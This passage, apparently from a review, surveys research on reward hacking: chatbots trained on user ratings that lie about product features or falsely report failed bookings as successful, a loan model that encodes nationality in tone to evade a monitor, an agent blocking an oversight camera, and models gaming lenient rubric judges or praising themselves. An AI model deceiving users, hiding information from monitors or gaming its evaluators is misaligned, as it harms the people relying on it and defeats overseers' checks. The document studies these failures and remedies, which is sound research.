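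Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking in this experiment, but their follow-up test doesn't quite support that. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too. They didn't have the computing resources to find out which, since a run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days.

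They raised the problem with Wen and colleagues, who replied that the limited information was part of the design because real evaluators also work with limited information. This reply has some merit, since people often rate answers about documents they haven't read. But the original paper presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it has no means of answering.

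The critique reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the training reward was based on running the programs and checking their output, so it measured part of what the researchers wanted. That makes the programming result more informative than the reading result, even with only ten evaluators. The reading result shows only that arguments selected in training to please a reward model without the passage could also mislead people who had it. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

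### Ratings before and after the outcome

The reward models in the reading experiment lacked information that already existed. A customer rating a shopping assistant has a different difficulty, because the result of the purchase is still in the future. Liang and colleagues express this with two estimates of the same utility U, which depends on the true state of the world s, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution:

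foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from a world model that has not seen the conversation

The chatbot can change the foresight estimate by changing what the customer believes. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K, but the shop has none. A television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the customer is 90% convinced. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the purchase is actually worth −1. If the chatbot told the truth, the customer would buy nothing, which is worth 0 by either estimate. The customer would therefore rate the lie above the truth when judging by foresight, but below it when judging by hindsight.

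In the experiment, each customer faced three products from one of ten categories and had one feature that the product had to have. The chatbot could see a table of prices and eight features per product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer bought nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacked the required feature
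- U = (lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid) if the product was suitable

In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860. The score was 1 for buying the first and 0.77 for buying the second. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television, at $1,010, whose listing gave no resolution. The chatbot claimed that this one had 8K too, and the customer bought it.

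Llama-3.1-70B played all the customers in training, and the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons in which it chose between conversations. After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, the Llama-2-7B chatbot earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys an unsuitable product, which is worse than buying nothing. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training directly on the comparisons did somewhat less damage, with a utility of −0.51 and a rating of 0.95.

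The remedy was to simulate the outcome before asking for feedback. The simulated customer bought a product, found out whether it had the required feature, and only then chose between the conversations. With reinforcement learning, this gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't have to be very good.

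Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings a rater's comparison closer to the true one. Suppose each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. After N steps of hindsight, the remaining error in the difference between two policies' values is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, out of a possible total value of 10. With 50 steps it is about 0.05. The proof counts only the error from stopping early, so it doesn't cover an outcome that was simulated wrongly.

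Training with hindsight also doesn't help with outcomes that the customer never sees. In one scenario, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that a customer needed, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained this way claimed that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no way of knowing about the cheaper one.

200 real people tried two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given with hindsight. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios and rated the service straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

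| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a company that compared the two chatbots on satisfaction alone would have had no reason to avoid the worse one. However, the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the session took about five minutes.

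The people in this study tested the finished chatbots but did not train them. To check the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten further scenarios, and Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still agree in all ten about 6% of the time.

### Training on users' thumbs-up

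The shopping chatbot was trained on comparisons between conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead studied training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can get from users for free. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and collected its conversations with users, who were again played by other language models. They trained the model towards the conversations that users rated especially high and away from those rated especially low, then repeated the process with the updated model.

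In one setting, a booking assistant's tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had not tried to book. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour with their example of the hidden installation error. In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

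Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, so their experiments show that it can happen, but not how often. Because they thought it unrealistic that everyone who talks to a chatbot about a personal problem would reward bad advice, they ran a further experiment in which only some users were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into the susceptible users' background descriptions. Susceptible users may be harder to identify in real conversations.

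A random sample of conversations can easily miss behaviour this rare, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, making it look safer than it was. Using a judge model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. One would expect this if the judge failed to detect some manipulation, because undetected manipulation would still be rewarded.

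Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, and the two papers are consistent. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. Their doubts are about paid annotators, who rate output as a job and aren't looking for comfort or help with shopping. The evidence about annotators is weaker. The trained models in all these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates can't be taken as estimates for current products.

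### Rewarding one step at a time

One setting in Williams and colleagues' study poses a problem for the idea of waiting for outcomes before collecting ratings. Users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks. These users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, but the pleasure came before the harm, and the chatbot's first message had changed the person who would rate the second.

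Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of problem *multi-step reward hacking*: a strategy earns a high reward through several actions, at least two of which are needed together. They work at Google DeepMind, and their concern is that future systems will find such strategies too complicated for people to recognise. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages them, because it chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus all later rewards:

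r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* or MONA, maximises only

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A judge model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass.

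MONA used the same scores as ordinary training, but the program's score no longer influenced how the model learned to write tests. The model earned a lower measured reward than under ordinary training, but its programs did better on hidden tests. Both results came from ten training runs per method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because otherwise it would have been too good at the task to have much left to learn.

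In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances in neutral terms, and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

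One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers mistakenly reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still left it out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

They also tested approval that depends on outcomes. Instead of using the overseer's estimate, they scored the rewritten application by the loan decision a fixed copy of the model made. The reward hacking returned because the model learned which tone would influence the copy.

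Farquhar and colleagues object to Liang and colleagues on this basis. They accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, a single-step hack, but argue that rewarding outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible. They would rather keep feedback based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by improving the overseer's judgement.

The dishwasher case suggests they have a point even for simple shopping. The simulated outcome was accurate, but the chatbot's advice had determined which product the customer bought, and so which outcome they saw. In the loan experiment, the rewritten text likewise influenced the decision that determined its score.

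### When a short horizon helps

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because "short-term" means something different in each. Liang and colleagues study how far ahead the evaluator looks when scoring an output, and show that looking only at the present can be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues show that it can be useful for training to pass the credit for a later success back only one step. Their method, MONA, still needs an evaluator who thinks about the future, so it doesn't support training on instant ratings.

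Passing credit back one step helps when an early action can affect how a later one is scored, as when a coding system writes its own tests or a chatbot can change a user's mood before the user rates it. Passing credit back this way does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as a false claim about a television. In the test-writing experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

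In the television case, an overseer with the feature table could have rejected the false claim before anyone bought anything. The customer misjudged the television because they didn't have the table, so giving the rater better information would have worked as well as hindsight. Hindsight is more valuable when even well-informed people can't make a good forecast, which may be true of whether a program will survive a year of changes.

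The quality of the forecast also limits how short the horizon can be. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but an agent that blocked its view could push in a second. With a good forecast from the overseer, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box and stopped, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon still let it complete the task without blocking the camera.

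A system trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found it. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using the monitor's verdict as a training reward, since a capable system may then learn to hide the behaviour being monitored rather than stop it.

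## Training experiments in which an AI judge or a checklist is the reward

Developers can't check a medical answer by running tests, as they can with a program, and doctors can't grade every answer a model writes in training (about a million in one experiment described below). Developers therefore often have a judge model grade the answers against a rubric. Several studies from 2026 measured what a model learns from this, mostly by having other judges assess the same answers.

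### How a checklist becomes a reward

Training on a rubric repeats four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for a prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, typically 8 or 16.
3. A judge model reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
4. The training program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. It then makes answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

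If w is a criterion's weight and s is the judge's mark (1 for met, 0 for not met), the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns credit by avoiding them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria, including noting that the pain followed an accident (weight 8), not settling on a single certain diagnosis (9), listing urgent warning signs (10) and mentioning whiplash as a common injury (7). If these four were the whole rubric, an answer that left out only the warning signs would score 24/34, or 71%.

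This reward can go wrong because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, which a better judge would fix. It can also go wrong because the rubric leaves out something the patient needs, in which case even a perfect judge can give full marks to a bad answer.

### When the judge credits what is not there

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any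 gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore comes from how they apply the criteria.

When grading answers from the original model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel majority on 17.1% of the medical criteria and 24.2% of the science criteria, usually because it was too generous. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria in each subject.

Training then exploited the cheap judge's leniency. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also showed a rise of about 25 points under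 the cheap judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these false credits and had language models sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a mention of the right topic or a related idea as the precise claim the criterion required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

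The model failed these criteria even though it had the skill to meet most of them. In medicine, the panel gave the original model 0.75 out of 1 when the researchers showed it the rubric before it answered, and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the cheap judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. It taught the model to meet only some of the criteria it was capable of meeting, and also to satisfy the judge without meeting them.

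The model trained with the weaker judge still improved on one measure, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. All of these scores, however, come from checking answers against a rubric.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

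Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the original model to see what the rubric was missing. Panel judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

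| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had criteria, because their instructions named the first five qualities in this table. The instructions also said that a short, fully accurate answer should beat a long one with several errors. The comparison is therefore between criteria written for each question and general criteria that openly penalised length. Someone who likes long answers could dismiss part of the result, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. A 5 on that scale meant one or two minor errors and a 3 meant three or four errors, so the trained model's average answer probably contained more mistakes.

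The rubrics contained little to discourage this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

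They suggest that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can be misleading or padded. Some of the criteria are also poor. One criterion, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) from a rubric about a childhood elbow injury, requires each of two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice, which does not help a parent.

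The added errors seem to come mostly from added length. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed. The additional correct claims still don't help a patient who follows an incorrect one. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these findings are correlations and that they trained each configuration only once.

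### Whether adding up the criteria causes the damage

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar reversal and traces it to the addition in step four. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times, with different random seeds, and scored its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. Training raised average coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

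One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Under one criterion, an emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

In a repeat of the experiment, most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8 after 300 steps. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward rises before it falls, so a developer can stop training near the peak, but here the first checkpoint was already much worse than the original model.

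The proposed explanation is that a weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, as polish offset poor robustness in the earlier example. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning, but it may earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, which takes almost no skill. A model that can't reliably make that decision can recover the lost points by giving easy advice.

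The researchers tested this on the reward before doing any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the training judge score them again:

| Edit | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

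If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about six points. This test takes few resources, and a developer could run it on any rubric before training.

Their remedy, *ProRubric*, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failing, such as delaying urgent care.

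Grouping can change which answer scores higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose an emergency referral is worth 10 points, the reason for its urgency 4, and three tips for care at home 4 each, 26 in total. Answer A gives the reason and all the tips but omits the referral. Answer B gives only the referral and the reason. With a weighted sum, A scores 16/26 (62%) and B scores 14/26 (54%), so training favours the answer without the referral. If the referral and the reason form one group and the tips another, A loses the points for the reason because it omits the referral. A then scores 12/26 (46%), while B still scores 54%.

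Grouping also changes how much the model gains by improving on a single criterion. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the expected gain from making criterion i more likely is

(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold)

In a group of four, if each of the other three holds half the time, that probability is 1/8. An easy point on its own is therefore worth little until the rest of the group is nearly complete.

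The researchers then trained models on several versions of the reward. These are averages over three runs each, except for the original model:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Criteria grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
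| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone can't explain the loss. But in medicine, ProRubric did no better than asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10, which requires no regrouping. Every rubric-trained model in the table was less appropriate than the original model. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a model can still score higher by adding material.

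This doesn't refute Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the problem is what rubrics omit. Adding one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, improved the weighted sum by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria check. That is a fair reason to exclude it, but the overlap is also what one would expect if an important criterion had been missing. Combining the new criterion with grouping worked better than either alone, so each explanation probably accounts for part of the loss.

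A comparison with imitation suggests that the strength of the optimisation matters too. The collection that supplied the medical rubrics also includes example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. A model trained to imitate them scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the original model, and about matched ProRubric's HealthBench coverage, but it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. Choosing the best of six answers is much weaker optimisation than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. However, imitation also passes on whatever else was good about the example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation strength.

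Penalising distance from the original model was less useful. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which may be the best compromise in the study.

The results also depend on the subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered scores on a general set of criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria or scoring the list as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. ProRubric was slightly worse than the weighted sum at summarising research literature, where a user may want a long list.

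### What happens when researchers plant a bias in the judge

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which weaknesses the judge had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B on the reward

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout, and praise by the answer for itself. They tried each one on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions.

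Self-praise can earn reward in practice because an answer that asserts its own correctness can persuade a judge that doesn't check. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric judges. In Wang and colleagues' medical experiment, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the original model and 47.4 for a model trained on the clean score alone. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the decline, since the same model improved with the same kind of training when the reward didn't have this flaw.

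The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed layout in the medical task, perhaps because the model's answers there contained these features too rarely for training to reinforce them. In the medical task, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings around step 68 and the bonus for self-praise around step 460.

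Wang and colleagues relate the timing to how often a feature occurred in good answers early in training. They calculated an odds ratio:

(odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

The figure for blessings in medicine was 1.02, so blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers. For self-praise it was 0.57, so self-praise was more common in bad answers, and training for quality initially worked against it. This suggests that a short trial run can miss a hack that would appear in a longer one, though the pattern comes from six runs of one small model.

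The damage did not always show up on a general benchmark. After training on the instruction task, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, down from 31.7. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares whole answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours similar answers to the judge used in training.

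### Whether the stronger judge is only another proxy

Apart from the planted bonus, most of this evidence comes from comparing one model's judgements with another's. A sceptic could argue that the "better" judge is just a different proxy, and that it rates the trained model's output lower even though the output is no worse.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, both scores rose at first. Claude's then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. They argue that a fixed bias in a judge could not explain why one score fell while the other rose, because it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount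 throughout.

A judge's bias usually applies to a feature of the answer, and training changes how common that feature is. A fixed bias can therefore produce a changing error, unless it adds the same error to every answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bonus for self-praise never changed, but the biased and clean scores diverged as the model praised itself more often.

The same could happen to the stronger judge. In an invented example, the true quality of the answers stays at 60, but one judge adds 20 points to any answer with headings and bullet points, and the other subtracts 20. As the share of such answers grows from 10% to 90%, the first judge's average score rises from 62 to 78 and the second's falls from 58 to 42. The averages diverge as they did in the experiment, with no change in quality.

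Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the model changes. The divergence does show that at least one judge is increasingly wrong about the answers, but deciding which one requires other evidence.

Late in the science run, every answer hit the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Readers would be very unlikely to consider that an improvement.

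Comparisons with human experts also favour the stronger judges, but not by much. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on individual criteria with those of medical experts, on an agreement scale where 100 is perfect. The panel's joint verdict scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). But both studies ran these checks on existing collections of answers, not on the trained models' answers, so the checks don't rule out the problem Dandapanthula and colleagues described, in which a judge looks accurate until training changes the outputs.

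Using judges from several companies helps show which results are reliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare the same answers from the original and trained models without a rubric, and counted the pairs where each judge had a consistent preference. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the original model's answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the original in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

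The medical result therefore doesn't depend on a single judge's preferences, while the science result in that study may. No one measured whether the answers in either subject helped the people who asked the questions.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues' remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, leaves out a new random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a shortcut, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", from earning a reward every time.

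The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600), with and without dropping half the criteria. It also gives the best score the model trained without dropping any criteria reached at any point.

| Model and subject | Late, no dropout | Late, 50% dropout | Best, no dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
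| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

The method requires no extra calls to the judge, and the score on the full training rubric stayed within about a point of the score without dropout. In medicine, however, the 8B model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because the remaining criteria were too few to represent a good answer.

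The benefit is also uncertain, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. They repeated only the 4B medical model with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the second scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Since two runs of the same configuration differed by three points, the gains in medicine could easily be chance. The seven-point gain for the largest science model is more convincing.

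Theory also suggests only a modest effect. On average, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies the score differences between answers by 1 − f, and the training program then rescales them. An answer that exploits the judge therefore still comes out ahead on average, but its advantage becomes less reliable from step to step, particularly if it depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation for the method, not as a proven mechanism.

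Repeated criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole requirement is dropped half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain comes from the 4B medical model's second pair of runs. In the first pair, Block Dropout did worse than ordinary dropout (25.1 against 26.2).

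In every row of the table, the best earlier version of the model trained without dropout scored higher than the late average with dropout. A developer who can run the stronger judge every 20 steps would gain more by keeping that earlier version than by adding dropout, as long as the judge can be trusted.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric calls for, and when it stops rising, training has probably stopped teaching the model anything useful. In the medical runs with the cheap judge, stopping at that point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's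 score was highest. But the method takes the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect damage to qualities that the rubric leaves out.

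## Training experiments with image and video generators

Developers often train image generators on a reward model's score, which makes them harder to check than models trained on a rubric with explicit criteria, because a single number doesn't show which qualities it reflects. But the failures are often easy to see for someone who compares many pictures.

### How a generator learns from a score

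Most of the generators in this section start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, until a picture matching the user's prompt remains. A scoring model then grades the finished picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scoring models. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP, a model that compares images with text, retrained on people's preferences between pictures. The Aesthetic Score uses a small network on top of CLIP to predict how attractive a picture is, and ImageReward predicts preferences using a similar model called BLIP.

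Two methods train a generator using such a score. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, a *policy gradient* method that treats each noise-removal step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. It needs only the score itself. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which calculates how small changes to the picture would change the score, then traces this back through the generator to adjust its weights. This requires a score that changes smoothly with the picture.

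The DDPO paper identifies overoptimisation as a common problem and leaves it to future work. DRaFT's developers encountered it and, according to Hong and colleagues, reported that trained models sometimes lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward.

Many recent experiments use Flow-GRPO, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flow-GRPO*. Newer generators turn the same starting noise into the same picture every time, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the steps to let the generator try alternatives. It makes a group of pictures for each prompt and, as in training on a rubric, favours those that score above the group average. How strongly it does so depends on each picture's *advantage*:

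advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

### Pictures that score higher and look worse

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to draw the right objects in the right number, colour and position. An object detector supplied the reward. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of these skills, rose from 63% to 95%. But on a separate set of prompts, the DeQA score for image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and the ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44.

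The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. Accuracy again reached 95%, while DeQA stayed at 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03, so the same generator was able to draw the right objects without making the pictures ugly.

Rewards for writing text in a picture have a similar gap. Liu and colleagues used

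reward = max(1 − edits / length, 0)

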